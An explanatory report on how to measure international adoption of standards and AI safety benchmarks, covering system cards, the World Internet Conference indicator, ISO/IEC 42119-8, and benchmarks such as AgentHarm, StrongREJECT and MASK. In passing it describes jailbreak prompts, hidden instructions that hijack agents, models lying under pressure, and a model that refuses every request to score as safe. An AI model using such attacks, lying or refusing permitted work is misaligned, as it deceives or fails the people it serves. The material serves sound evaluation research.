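|---|---|---|
| Published a related national standard | 60 of 100 | As publication only, because 5 of the standards are not equivalent |
| Adopted the text | 55 of 100 | As 40 identical and 15 modified |
| Adopted the text without technical changes | 40 of 100 | As identical adoption |
| Cite the standard in law | 25 of 100 | With the number that require it and the number that only permit it |
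| Apply it in full, among those assessed | 6 of 10 | With the number assessed and how the assessors chose them |
| Apply it in full, among all 100 | Unknown | As a range from 6 to 96 |

The 55 jurisdictions that adopted the text and the 25 with a law can't be added to make 80 adopters, because many may be in both groups. The number in at least one group is between 55, if all 25 with a law also adopted the text, and 80, if none did. Finding the exact number requires a list of the jurisdictions in each group.

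The assessors know for certain that six jurisdictions apply the standard in full and four do not. The range in the last row therefore runs from 6, if none of the other 90 apply it in full, to 96, if all of them do.

The 10 jurisdictions assessed may not resemble the other 90, because assessors often begin with governments that volunteer or that have a law to examine. Assuming that they do would narrow the range to a single estimate of 60 jurisdictions in all. Suppose instead that all 10 came from the 25 jurisdictions that cite the standard in law, that the same proportion of those 25 apply it in full, and that none of the other 75 do. The total would then be 15, a quarter of that estimate.

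Choosing the 10 at random would remove this bias, but 10 is still a small sample. If 6 of the 10 apply the standard in full, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all jurisdictions that do so runs from roughly 26 to 88 per cent. Assessors could estimate the share more precisely by examining more jurisdictions, choosing some at random from each of three groups: those with identical standards, those with modified ones, and those with none.

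Sixty per cent of all jurisdictions published a related standard, and 60 per cent of those assessed apply the standard in full. Because the percentages match, someone writing a press release could easily combine them into the claim that 60 per cent of countries have adopted and apply the standard, which the data do not support.

### Common errors

Counting members as adopters is a mistake, even when the members have made a demanding promise. FATF says that each of the 205 jurisdictions in its network has committed "at the highest political level" to implementing its Recommendations, but in 2022 Lewis found only four with good ratings on all 40. More than half of the Basel Committee members in its figures had not finished implementation over three and a half years after the deadline the members had agreed on.

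Ignoring modifications is harder to spot because the count may be accurate. In the invented example, it is true that 55 jurisdictions have adopted the standard, but a smoke alarm manufacturer who concluded that all 55 accept the same alarm could be wrong about the 15 that modified the standard. The mistake is most serious when a modification changes the requirement the reader cares about, such as how loud the alarm must be. The modified standard may be adequate for a reader who cares about something else, so it is better to report the modifications than to exclude those countries.

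Treating missing evidence as non-adoption can make a standard look like a failure. Assessors know that 6 of the 100 jurisdictions in the example apply the standard in full, but 90 have not been examined. Reporting that "only 6 per cent apply it" would count those 90 as non-adopters. A researcher makes the same mistake by relying on a catalogue with no entry and overlooking an endorsement notice in an official bulletin, or by assuming that an AI developer didn't run a safety test because it didn't publish the score.

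Under the Basel Committee's handbook, a jurisdiction that has not published all its final rules by a set date is graded non-compliant by default, because the Committee knows that the rules are missing. When the jurisdiction publishes them, the grade changes to "to be determined" until the assessors have finished. A spreadsheet of adopters can likewise have separate entries for "no" and "not known". The number of unknowns should appear next to the adoption rate, since a rate of 60 per cent means something quite different with 90 unknowns than with none.

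## Measuring who uses an AI safety benchmark

A country can adopt a standard in text, in law or in practice, but for AI safety benchmarks there is little evidence of the first two. A national catalogue will not list a benchmark that no standards body has approved. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act, NIST's framework for managing AI risks and China's interim rules on generative AI all increase the demand for evidence of safety without requiring a particular benchmark. Much of the public evidence of adoption in practice is in system cards (also called model cards), the reports that developers publish with their models.

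### The World Internet Conference's indicator

At least one organisation already uses system cards to measure international adoption. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which came out in November, assesses how well 24 countries are prepared for the risks of the most capable AI systems. It has 130 yes-or-no questions, grouped under 22 indicators, and relies on public information available by 31 August. Indicator 2.2, on benchmarks and evaluation datasets, has six of the questions:

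- 2.2.1: Has anyone in the country released an AI safety benchmark or testing tool?
- 2.2.2: Has anyone in the country released a dataset for safety evaluation?
- 2.2.3: Do public records show updates or maintenance of these benchmarks or datasets?
- 2.2.4: Does anyone in the country take part in international joint evaluations or share evaluation protocols?
- 2.2.5: Does the government or a public institution run an evaluation platform or service?
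- 2.2.6: Have foreign institutions used a benchmark or dataset from the country to evaluate models?

The Conference lists foreign model and system cards as its source for the question on foreign use. Assessors use the answers to all six questions to place the country in one of five tiers. They start at the top tier and stop at the first one whose conditions the country meets, without adding up points.

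| Tier | Conditions |
|---|---|
| S | A benchmark, a dataset and records of maintenance; joint evaluations or a public platform; and foreign use |
| A | A benchmark or a dataset; records of maintenance; and at least one of joint evaluations, a public platform and foreign use |
| B | A benchmark or a dataset, and at least one of maintenance, joint evaluations, a public platform and foreign use |
| C | At least one of a benchmark, a dataset and a public platform |
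| D | None of these three |

Tier S requires foreign use because the indicator covers the development, upkeep and "international influence" of a country's benchmarks. A country's universities can release and update a benchmark, and its government can pay for a platform, but evaluators abroad decide whether to use the benchmark. Without this condition, a country could reach the top tier with a large collection of tests that nobody elsewhere had run.

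A country can reach Tier A without any foreign users, for instance with a government platform and a benchmark that its makers maintain. If evaluators all over the world use a country's benchmark but there is no public record of maintenance, the country gets only Tier B.

The published percentages imply that between 8 and 11 of the 24 countries are in Tier S or A for the benchmark indicator. It is one of a group of four, which makes 96 assessments, and 34 per cent of these, or 33, are in the top two tiers. Safety research accounts for 11 of the 33 and control over deployment for 5, which leaves 17 for benchmarks and adversarial testing together. Fewer than 40 per cent of countries are in the top two tiers for adversarial testing, so it accounts for at most 9 and benchmarks for at least 8. No indicator in the group has more than 11. The most likely figure for benchmarks is 8, because "fewer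 than 40%" would be an odd description of a third or less, which suggests that adversarial testing has 9. This doesn't show how many countries have foreign users, since some may have reached Tier A on other grounds.

The World Internet Conference became an international organization in 2022 and has its headquarters in Beijing. Zeng Yi (Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance) and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (University of Cambridge) led the programme behind the report. The writing group came from Zeng's two institutions, the Conference and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. Contributors included the British Standards Institution and several Chinese AI developers, such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent.

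The Beijing institute also has its own benchmark, ForesightSafety Bench, which the report cites when discussing safety benchmarks. If one foreign developer used it, China would get a "Yes" on foreign use. The writers therefore had an interest in how the question was worded, although nothing suggests that this affected any country's tier. The World Internet Conference gives countries no overall scores or ranks, so there is less to gain from a high tier.

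### One foreign user is enough

A single foreign user is enough for a "Yes". If one laboratory in Toronto runs an American benchmark once and reports the result in an appendix, the United States gets the same answer as it would if every developer in the world used it. The question is also about the country, so a "Yes" doesn't support a claim about any particular benchmark.

Whether a use counts as foreign depends on where the benchmark was made. If the same five American developers use one benchmark from the United States and one from Singapore, the answer is "No" for the United States and "Yes" for Singapore. This is reasonable for a measure of a country's influence abroad, but it favours countries with few developers of their own, because nearly all potential users of their benchmarks are foreign. It also counts a German developer's use of a French benchmark as foreign, although the EU's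 AI rules apply to both countries.

A "No" means only that the assessors found no evidence in the sources they searched. The Conference acknowledges that countries differ in how much they disclose, and so do developers. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the cards of models that anyone can download. Whether a card contained safety terms depended more on who developed the model than on its popularity or technical features. Popularity explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how thorough the documentation was. A search of system cards therefore partly measures how much developers document, and a benchmark may seem little used because the developers who run it publish little.

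Disclosure also changes over time. According to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates AI companies on how much they disclose, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The biggest gaps were in information about training data, computing resources and effects after release, so the fall does not prove that companies published fewer test results. If they did, a benchmark would appear to have fewer users even if every company that used it kept running it.

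The question on foreign use doesn't cover which version of a benchmark the foreign institution used, or under what protocol. In its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), xAI, the American developer of the Grok models, reports using "a modified version" of MASK, a set of questions that tests whether a model lies under pressure. xAI followed the evaluation method of the benchmark's makers but didn't list its changes to the dataset. Under ISO/IEC's rules for national standards, a country that changed a standard without identifying the changes would not count as an adopter. But xAI's use would count in full under the Conference's question for any country other than the United States that could claim MASK as its own.

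The World Internet Conference plans to publish a report every year, so it could make the question more precise. The simplest improvement would be to follow each "Yes" with the name of the benchmark, its foreign users and the version they ran.

### Five measures instead of one

No single number can show how widely a benchmark is used, how far it has spread and whether the resulting scores are comparable. Five measures cover most of this:

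- the share of developers that report using the benchmark;
- the number of jurisdictions with at least one such developer;
- the share of these developers that are in the leading jurisdiction;
- the number of independent evaluators that use the benchmark, and where they are;
- the share of users that follow the same protocol.

The share of developers that use a benchmark depends on which developers are included, so whoever counts them should fix the list before opening any cards. One possible starting point is *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a tool that collects evaluation results and lists 35 developers with the number of models and benchmarks submitted for each. Six developers that use the benchmark would be 60 per cent of a list of ten leading developers but 17 per cent of a list of 35. The shorter list suits a claim about the most capable models, while the longer one is better for a claim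 about the industry.

The number of jurisdictions should be reported with the leading jurisdiction's share of users, because a benchmark can have users in four jurisdictions even when 17 of its 20 users are in one of them. Comparing that share with the jurisdiction's share of all developers on the list also helps. If 85 per cent of the listed developers are American, it is unsurprising for 85 per cent of the users to be American too.

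Independent evaluators should be counted separately from developers because developers choose which results to publish. A developer may report a benchmark because its model does well on it, then drop it when a later model does badly. A university or government institute that made neither the benchmark nor the models has less reason to report selectively. Its use of a benchmark is therefore better evidence that people other than developers think the test is worth running.

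The protocol is the hardest to check. Two users share a protocol only if all their settings match, so a model card that omits any setting should count as "not known". There may be many such cards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found that safety sections often include a warning that a model may generate harmful content but don't specify how anyone tested it.

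Small differences in scoring can change which model looks safer. Shaik and colleagues ran five well-known sets of safety and bias tests on 26 small language models, collecting more than 700,000 answers. In most of the tests, an automated judge gave each answer 1 if it was safe, 0 if it was harmful and 0.5 if it was ambiguous. In HarmBench, 0.5 meant that the model had neither done what was asked nor refused, while in Simple Safety Tests it meant that the answer was potentially unsafe.

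Suppose model A gives 60 safe answers, 10 harmful ones and 30 ambiguous ones, while model B gives 75 safe answers and 25 harmful ones. If ambiguous answers count as half safe, both models have an average score of 0.75. If an evaluator counts them as safe, A wins 90 to 75. If the evaluator counts them as harmful, B wins 75 to 60. Shaik and colleagues found that rankings changed significantly in this way even though the models' answers stayed the same. Small models often produce confused or irrelevant text, so the problem is probably less severe for the largest models. Still, two developers who use the same items and judge may need to agree on how to count ambiguous answers before anyone can compare their scores.

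### A worked case

In a hypothetical example, a list has ten developers, seven in the United States and one each in France, China and South Korea. Six of them, five American and one French, report results on a safety benchmark. Three of the six follow the same protocol, and no independent evaluator has published a result.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that use the benchmark | 6 of 10 | 60% |
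| Jurisdictions with a user | The United States and France | 2 of 4 |
| Users in the leading jurisdiction | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| Independent evaluators | None | 0 |
| Users on the same protocol | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Developers with comparable scores | 3 of 10 | 30% |

A press release could truthfully state that most leading developers use the benchmark and that it has users on both sides of the Atlantic, without mentioning that five of the six users are in one country or that a buyer could compare only three of the ten developers' models. Anyone who reports that 60 per cent of the developers use the benchmark should therefore also report that a buyer could compare models from only 30 per cent of them.

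In this example, American developers make up 70 per cent of the list and 83 per cent of the benchmark's users, so the users are somewhat more American than the industry. Five of the seven American developers use the benchmark (71 per cent), compared with one of the three others (33 per cent). This difference could easily be due to chance, because with only three developers outside the United States, one more foreign user would double the 33 per cent.

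The case for calling the benchmark international depends heavily on the French developer. If that developer stopped reporting results on it, the share of developers using the benchmark would fall only from 60 to 50 per cent, but all the remaining users would be American. Unless the French developer is one of the three on the same protocol, nobody can use the benchmark to compare an American model with a foreign one.

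A benchmark can gain users without becoming more international. The share of developers using it would rise to 80 per cent if either the other two American developers or the Chinese and South Korean developers adopted it. If the American developers did, its users would still be in two jurisdictions, and the American share of users would rise to 88 per cent. If the Chinese and South Korean developers did, it would have users in all four jurisdictions, and the American share would fall to 63 per cent.

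The answer to the World Internet Conference's question is "Yes" in all but one of these situations. If the benchmark is American and the French developer stops using it, the answer becomes "No", even though five developers still use it. If the benchmark is French, the answer is "Yes" whether or not the French developer uses it, because the American users are foreign.

### Two benchmarks in system cards

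Such a count could begin with AgentHarm and StrongREJECT, for example. AgentHarm tests whether a model acting as an agent, for instance by using software tools, will carry out malicious tasks such as fraud and cybercrime. StrongREJECT tests refusals, and according to AI News, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the only model with a result for it in Stanford's table.

xAI's card for Grok 4.20, dated 7 April 2026, includes AgentHarm but not StrongREJECT. However, StrongREJECT has independent users. *A Safety Report*, by researchers at Fudan University, the Shanghai Innovation Institute, Deakin University in Australia and the University of Illinois, used it on several recent models, including GPT-5.2.

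| Measure | AgentHarm | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| Known developer users | xAI | OpenAI |
| Known not to report it | None | xAI |
| Jurisdictions of known developer users | United States | United States |
| Use by European and Chinese developers | Not known | Not known |
| Known independent evaluators | None | One team, from China, Australia and the United States |

This count of users is a minimum, because it comes from one 2026 card and Stanford's table and includes no European or Chinese card. An adoption rate calculated from it would be meaningless, since AgentHarm would get 100 per cent (one developer of one) and StrongREJECT 50 per cent (one of two). A proper rate needs the latest card from every developer on a fixed list, including Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek and European ones such as Mistral.

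The evidence shows that the choice of measure matters. Each benchmark has one known user if only developers are counted. Counting evaluators as well gives StrongREJECT known users in three countries, at least one of which is foreign to the benchmark's home country, whichever that is. StrongREJECT would therefore earn its home country a "Yes" from the World Internet Conference if the assessors accepted evaluators' reports as well as developers' cards. The question's wording allows this because it refers to foreign "institutions".

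Even a single company may run AgentHarm differently from one model to another. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (20 August 2025) describes running the benchmark both with and without jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. For Grok 4.20, xAI ran it only without jailbreaks and reported a violation rate of 30 per cent, so readers can't tell whether Grok has become better at resisting jailbreaks on malicious tasks. A count of AgentHarm users would include xAI in both years without showing this change.

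A developer's use of its own test isn't adoption, however many results it publishes. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, reports results on prohibited content from the company's own "Production Benchmarks", which represent difficult conversations from real use. OpenAI had a good reason to introduce them, because its earlier tests had become relatively saturated, meaning that they no longer left much room to measure progress.

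xAI also reports results on its own set of several thousand harmful requests, in six languages. Grok 4.20 had a violation rate of 0 per cent on these requests in ordinary chat, compared with 30 per cent on AgentHarm. The tests cover different situations, so the gap doesn't show that xAI's own test is too easy. But a card with only the company's own test would have given a much more reassuring impression.

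The same card shows that a nearly empty table of benchmarks can understate how much public testing developers do. Besides AgentHarm and the modified MASK, xAI used AgentDojo, which measures whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, and WMDP, which tests knowledge useful for making weapons. It also used a flattery test from Anthropic and a manipulation test from OpenAI, both competitors. If each developer picks a different dozen tests, a table that tracks only a few will be mostly blank because the developers lack a common test, even though they all publish plenty of results.

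### A catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks

Developers have many AI safety benchmarks to choose from. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 released between 2018 and 2026. One sheet describes each benchmark, including its task, size, languages, licence and whether its code and data are available. Another gives each metric's mathematical definition and any differences from the usual meaning of its name. Further sheets cover the papers behind the benchmarks and activity in their online code repositories.

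Only 7 of the 195 benchmarks, or under 4 per cent, are in the catalogue's "Popular" tier, which is for benchmarks that are clearly a standard choice among researchers or have many verified citations. This suggests that few safety benchmarks serve as common reference points, but the tier doesn't measure use by developers. Researchers may cite a benchmark to criticise it, or list it among earlier work without running it. AdvBench, a set of harmful prompts, is one of the most cited benchmarks in the field, with over 2,600 citations, but that count doesn't show how many developers on a list of ten report it.

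The number of new benchmarks quadrupled to 57 in 2023, around when GPT-4 was released, and then fell by 18 per cent in 2024. Solanke sees this as a possible shift from making benchmarks to selecting and improving them. If so, developers may begin to converge on fewer tests. The fall could also mean that researchers have lost interest, and only repeated counts of users would show which explanation is right.

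#### Languages

Of the 195 benchmarks, 165 (85 per cent) are only in English. Developers anywhere can run an English benchmark, so it can still gain users in many jurisdictions, but its scores only measure how a model behaves in English. If a South Korean developer reports a low failure rate on an English test, its customers still don't know how the model responds to harmful requests in Korean.

Results on tests of ability give some reason to worry that a model that scores well in one language or dialect will do worse in another. Stanford HAI describes a Slovenian test of common sense on which several leading models lost close to half their accuracy when the questions were in a regional dialect instead of standard Slovenian. Refusing a harmful request is a different skill from answering a question about everyday life, so safety scores might hold up better or worse. Either way, a count of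 the jurisdictions using a safety benchmark should also record the languages in which each user ran it.

#### Metrics with the same name

The catalogue's sheet on metrics lists three benchmarks with a "safety score", but each score measures something different. NESSiE's depends on whether the model withholds information it has been told not to reveal, CASTLE's measures safety for individual users, and MedSafetyBench's is a weighted score for medical safety. A model could score well on one and badly on another without any inconsistency.

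Benchmarks are just as inconsistent in how they calculate "attack success rate", the share of attempts that get past a model's safeguards. Some count every successful attempt, while others count each type of attack once or grade how harmful the answer is. If 20 of an attacker's 100 prompts succeed, all using the same trick, the first method gives 20 successes and the second gives one.

A single benchmark can produce several scores. NESSiE pairs a request for forbidden information with a request for information the user may have. Evaluators can then calculate how often a model is safe, how often it is helpful and how often it is both. A model that refuses every request gets a perfect safety score but fails on the other two measures. If one developer publishes the safety score and another the combined score, both use NESSiE but their results aren't comparable. A tally should therefore record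 the metric as well as the benchmark.

Solanke supports this argument with examples but did not calculate how often a shared name refers to different metrics across the whole catalogue, so the examples may be unusually bad. They still show that a shared name is not enough reason to compare two scores.

#### Maintenance

The catalogue classifies 137 of the benchmarks' code repositories (70 per cent) as stale, as well as 96 of their datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Stale code hinders adoption if it no longer runs or depends on a scoring service that has closed. Each new user then has to repair it, and different repairs may produce different scores.

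A dataset that hasn't changed for two years may be finished, and leaving the items alone keeps new scores comparable with old ones. An inactive repository is a bad sign when users have reported faults and nobody has answered, but a much weaker one when the benchmark still works. However, items that have been public for years are more likely to have ended up in models' training data.

The World Internet Conference's question on maintenance can't distinguish these cases either. A country can meet the condition with a public record of an update, and the rules for the tier don't specify how recent the update must be. A benchmark could pass even if its makers updated it once and then abandoned it, and a sound benchmark might fail because it never needed an update.

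### What benchmark makers know about their users

One way to find out who uses a benchmark might be to ask the people who make benchmarks. Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five of them between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026). Four worked in industry and one at a university, and their benchmarks covered subjects such as mental health, bias and toxic language. The interviews lasted about an hour and included questions about how the participants tested models in their own work.

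The benchmark makers often didn't know who used their benchmarks, or whether anyone did. One had put a benchmark on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference but wasn't sure whether other developers had adopted it. Two of the five makers had adapted or tried out their benchmarks with clients, but they also lacked information about wider use. Counting users therefore has to start from the users' published reports, and a benchmark's maker can do little more than suggest where to look.

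The participants also said that they did not use published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. Those in industry relied on internal methods, including records of real conversations, user feedback and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They needed these evaluations to make decisions about real products. One participant contrasted this work with the fixed benchmarks published in journals or at conferences.

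Li and colleagues interviewed five people, recruited through professional contacts and social media, who can't represent the whole field. xAI's card alone shows that some developers run published safety benchmarks. But the interviews raise the possibility that a developer runs a public benchmark for its system card and relies on private tests to decide whether to release the model. A count of system cards can't rule this out, and would include the developer as a user even though the benchmark had no effect on its decisions.

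One participant thought that companies often develop and publicise safety benchmarks for public relations, and said it was generally unclear what should follow from a good or bad score. Another feared that benchmarks could give developers a false sense of safety, but also thought they could help outsiders hold developers to account. Outsiders can do this even if the developer ignores the score, as long as the developer publishes it with the protocol. To find out whether developers also rely on the benchmark, someone would have to ask them what score would have made them delay the release.

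## Current AI evaluation documents put to the checks

On 13 October 2026 Amandeep Singh Gill, the United Nations special envoy for digital technologies, called for minimum standards for AI testing, similar to those for accounting. According to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must*, he also wanted certified independent auditors. He apparently thought that no such standards existed yet. Governments, companies and a consortium have produced several documents and schemes that people might call international, but some of the descriptions are exaggerated.

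### ISO/IEC 42119-8, a draft on testing generative AI

ISO/IEC 42119-8 is a planned document on testing chatbots and other systems that generate text from a text prompt. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, the British standards body's page on the proposal, says it is needed because testers assess these systems in fragmented ways and industry increasingly wants common methods. The document would cover how to assess quality, including safety, and how to interpret and record the results. The proposal focuses on red teaming through prompts, so attacks such as poisoning a model's training data are outside its scope. It treats benchmarking as a complementary method.

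The proposal also rules out quantitative details such as a minimum number of prompts, so a laboratory that used 50 prompts and one that used 5,000 could both comply. If a system fails on one prompt in a hundred, the first laboratory has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no failures ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$), while the second is almost certain to see some. A qualitative rule could still require testers to justify the number they chose, which would help readers interpret the result. But the document would standardise at most part of the evaluation protocol, and it would not supply test items or a pass mark.

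In June 2026 ISO listed the project at stage 20.00, which means the committee had registered it in its work programme. ISO also noted that a working group had prepared a draft. *Artificial intelligence*, the record kept by the German standards body DIN, gave the same status in July. The only completed ballot in the public records was on whether to start the work, and it closed on 10 June 2025, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*. A ballot on the text takes eight weeks, so one could have taken place since July, and the status is worth checking on ISO's page before quoting it.

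The full reference, "ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8", identifies the document as a planned Technical Specification (TS). AWI stands for "approved work item", which means that the project has been approved but the text has not. ISO publishes a Technical Specification when a subject is still under technical development or when its members can't immediately agree on an International Standard. It intends such documents for immediate use and feedback, and may later turn them into International Standards.

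A Technical Specification is easier to approve than an International Standard. The rules of procedure in ISO/IEC (2026) require two-thirds of the votes of the committee's participating members, the national standards bodies that have undertaken to work on its projects. An International Standard must also go to a 12-week vote of all national bodies, and no more than a quarter of all the votes may be negative. Suppose 40 participating members vote, 27 for and 13 against, and nobody else votes. The text passes as a Technical Specification, because 27 is just over two-thirds of 40, but fails as an International Standard, because 13 is more than a quarter.

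At stage 20.00, the document can accurately be called a "draft" or an "approved work item". It can be called an "ISO/IEC Technical Specification" once it is published, and an "International Standard" only if ISO and IEC later convert it. ISO/IEC (2025) warn readers on the cover of a draft about AI terminology not to call it an International Standard before publication.

*Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a press release from the Singaporean government agencies IMDA and EnterpriseSG, is less careful. It opens by saying that Singapore "has put forward a new international standard", which it then calls the first of its kind for generative AI. The subheading does call it a "proposed standard", but a journalist who copied only the first paragraph would report a working draft as a finished document.

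ISO's labels may matter less in law. The TBT Agreement defines a standard by its content and approval, so there is a good case for counting a published Technical Specification with guidelines for repeated use as a standard. ISO and IEC would also be the right kind of body. The case is much weaker before publication. Article 2.4 also covers standards that are about to be completed, but a text that has not gone to a vote hardly fits that description.

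This candidate offers wider opportunities to take part than any other. More than 35 national bodies and 250 experts, from countries including the United States and China, were due at the committee's meeting in Singapore in April 2026. IMDA and EnterpriseSG also arranged training for south-east Asian countries, and ISO held a workshop for standards bodies and policymakers from 15 countries. Both are some evidence on the development dimension. ISO lists consumer, trade union and industry organisations among those that can follow the committee's work.

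Attendance at a large meeting doesn't show who is writing the text. For a committee of this size, ISO and IEC require only five participating members to nominate experts before a project can start. A checker should ask for the working group's list of experts and its replies to comments. The checker should also ask whether national bodies commented on the draft Technical Specification before the final ballot, because ISO and IEC allow a committee to skip that stage.

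No country can have adopted 42119-8 yet, because it has no final text. The Singaporean guidelines that the draft builds on do have prospective users. In May 2026 Singapore announced a programme to accredit firms that test AI systems. The programme will assess these firms against guidelines such as IMDA's "Starter Kit". According to The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), Ernst & Young, PwC and several smaller firms expressed early interest. They would be using a national document, and ISO's committee could still change whatever it takes from it.

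The project could also be cancelled before publication. ISO and IEC automatically cancel work that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months. DIN gives the project's start date as 12 September 2025, so the deadline would be in September 2028.

### The international Network's guidance on automated evaluation

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed guidance, now public, for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models on behalf of businesses and governments. Under the guidance, evaluators should decide why they are testing, define exactly what they want to measure, and then look for an existing benchmark that fits. They should avoid tests on which all the best models already score highly, and consider whether a model may have been trained on the questions. If a program does the scoring, they should compare its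 scores with those people give on a representative sample of answers.

Most of this concerns tests of capability. The Network left out red teaming, tests of AI agents and tests of propensity (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way). It also left out studies of whether AI helps people do harmful things, and automated tests of whether a model refuses requests. StrongREJECT and the university group's 500 requests are therefore outside its scope. So is AgentHarm, although the Network says that many of its recommended practices also suit agents. MASK, the lying test, looks like a test of propensity, which would exclude it too. The guidance gives evaluators no agreed method for the safety tests that matter most to the journalist in the example.

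*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from AISI, the Network's British member institute, describes the guidance as agreed between institutes and as the Network's first of this kind. It is therefore fairly clear who approved the guidance, but not by what procedure, since AISI gives no voting rule or record of objections. Industry and civil society organisations joined the members at a meeting in Seoul that month, but the guidance was complete by then, so their attendance is little evidence that they helped draft it.

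Outsiders had a better chance to influence the American document behind it, NIST AI 800-2. NIST published an initial draft on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments from anyone for 60 days, though it did not plan to publish them. The Network names 800-2 as the most notable document it built on, and took guidance from it for three principles of protocol design: comparability, resemblance to real use, and control of costs. The Network's links lead to the initial draft, so if NIST changes 800-2 in response to comments, an evaluator who follows them could work from a superseded text.

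NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) shows how closely the Network's work was tied to American work. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) founded the Network in 2024 and hosted its members in San Diego in December 2025. NIST wrote that the preliminary consensus that followed "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts", and that CAISI took part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence".

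This weakens any claim that the Network favours no country, but it doesn't make the guidance simply an American document. Governments pursue their interests in ISO's committees too. The guidance also refers to Singapore's Starter Kit and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes have published companion articles on questions it leaves open. To judge how impartial the process was, we would need to know which American suggestions the other members rejected.

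There is little evidence that the Network is open to new members. AISI and NIST both list the ten members, which do not include China or India, and neither mentions a procedure by which another government could join. The ten members cover 35 countries if every country in the European Union is counted. That is respectable coverage, but anyone who calls the Network an international standardizing body would have to show that any other WTO member could join. Mexico failed to show this for the dolphin agreement, even though that agreement had a written rule on joining.

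The members publicise their own work, which makes it easy to miscount the guidance's users. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) presented the guidance on a government page on 24 July. Australia contributed to the text through its AI safety institute, so the page shows a contributor distributing its own document. The announcements don't name any outside evaluator that has followed the guidance. Better evidence of adoption would be an evaluation report by a firm in a non-member country that cites the guidance and lists any departures from it.

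The document is currently a recommendation from ten governmental members on how to run one type of test. It is useful, particularly to an evaluator who would otherwise have to invent a protocol, but no international standardizing body has approved it.

### AILuminate and the MLCommons consortium

MLCommons is a non-profit engineering consortium that makes AI benchmarks, including MLPerf for performance and AILuminate for safety. Its working group on risk and reliability does the safety work. MLCommons invites outsiders to contribute to benchmarks through its working groups, which is easier for a small laboratory than approaching its national standards body, as ISO's formal process would require.

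Contributing to a standard gives an organisation less influence than having a say in the decision. The consortium in the earlier example accepted comments from anyone, but only members who paid $40,000 a year could vote. For AILuminate, the documents that would show who has a say are the membership agreement, the scale of fees and the rule for approving a new version. MLCommons would then need to show that organisations from every WTO member can join on equal terms. AILuminate would still not qualify under the EU's regulation, because MLCommons is not on the regulation's list.

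Under the heading "MLCommons Benchmarks Are Now in ISO Standards", MLCommons reports that parts 2 and 3 of the 42119 series cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing. The heading overstates the benchmarks' status. ISO (2025) published part 2 as a Technical Specification rather than an International Standard, and a tester can comply with a document without running a benchmark that it gives only as an example. MLCommons also doesn't say which of its benchmarks the two documents cite, so they may be MLPerf benchmarks, which don't measure safety.

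AILuminate may gain more from 42119-8, which MLCommons is helping to write. MLCommons says the document will address what makes a benchmark useful, while most of the British page covers red teaming. This difference is another reason to wait for the final text. MLCommons has a formal liaison with the committee, so it can nominate experts and propose new work, but only the national standards bodies can vote.

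MLCommons, which owns the AILuminate safety benchmark, is therefore helping to describe what a good benchmark looks like. It openly values this role, quoting the saying that "standards are made by those in the room". Its experience is a good reason to include it, but its ownership of AILuminate is a reason to check whether the draft's criteria fit that benchmark better than rival tests, and whether the makers of those tests could also take part.

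ISO and IEC could also approve a consortium's benchmark directly. Their rules let a committee adopt an outside organisation's existing document as a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO must convert or withdraw within six years. If the specification for a safety benchmark included the test items, any developer could buy a copy and train on them. If it left them out, the international approval would cover only the method, and MLCommons would still control the test items.

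MLCommons imagines developers in Tokyo, safety researchers in London and procurement officers in São Paulo all referring to the same standards. To show that AILuminate is used this way, MLCommons would have to name users in such places, with the version and language each of them ran. The procurement officers in São Paulo, for example, would need results in Portuguese. For governments, it also matters whether an agency ran the benchmark itself, asked suppliers for scores or wrote the benchmark into a rule. MLCommons's account of its work with ISO doesn't list such users, so it can't support a claim that AILuminate is in international use.

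### The Chinese and American national schemes

China's industry ministry began work on a safety benchmark in July 2026. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that a research centre under the ministry's leadership is responsible for it. The benchmark would test generative AI for content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness, and would cover 31 specific risks. Automated tests would give models many unusual inputs and try to get around their safeguards, and people would oversee the results.

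On Monday 13 July, the centre invited companies and experts to help build the benchmark, with applications due the next day. A foreign laboratory that needed a translation and its director's signature had little chance of applying in time. NIST gave people 60 days to comment on a finished draft. The comparison is slightly unfair, because applying to join a project takes less work than reviewing a technical document, and the centre may invite comments later.

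The centre wants the platform to support industrial compliance, so the benchmark may gain users quickly. If Chinese regulators required a score before a product could be sold, every foreign developer that wanted Chinese customers would have to run the test. The World Internet Conference would then give China a "Yes" for foreign use, although foreign developers would mostly be using the benchmark to gain access to the Chinese market.

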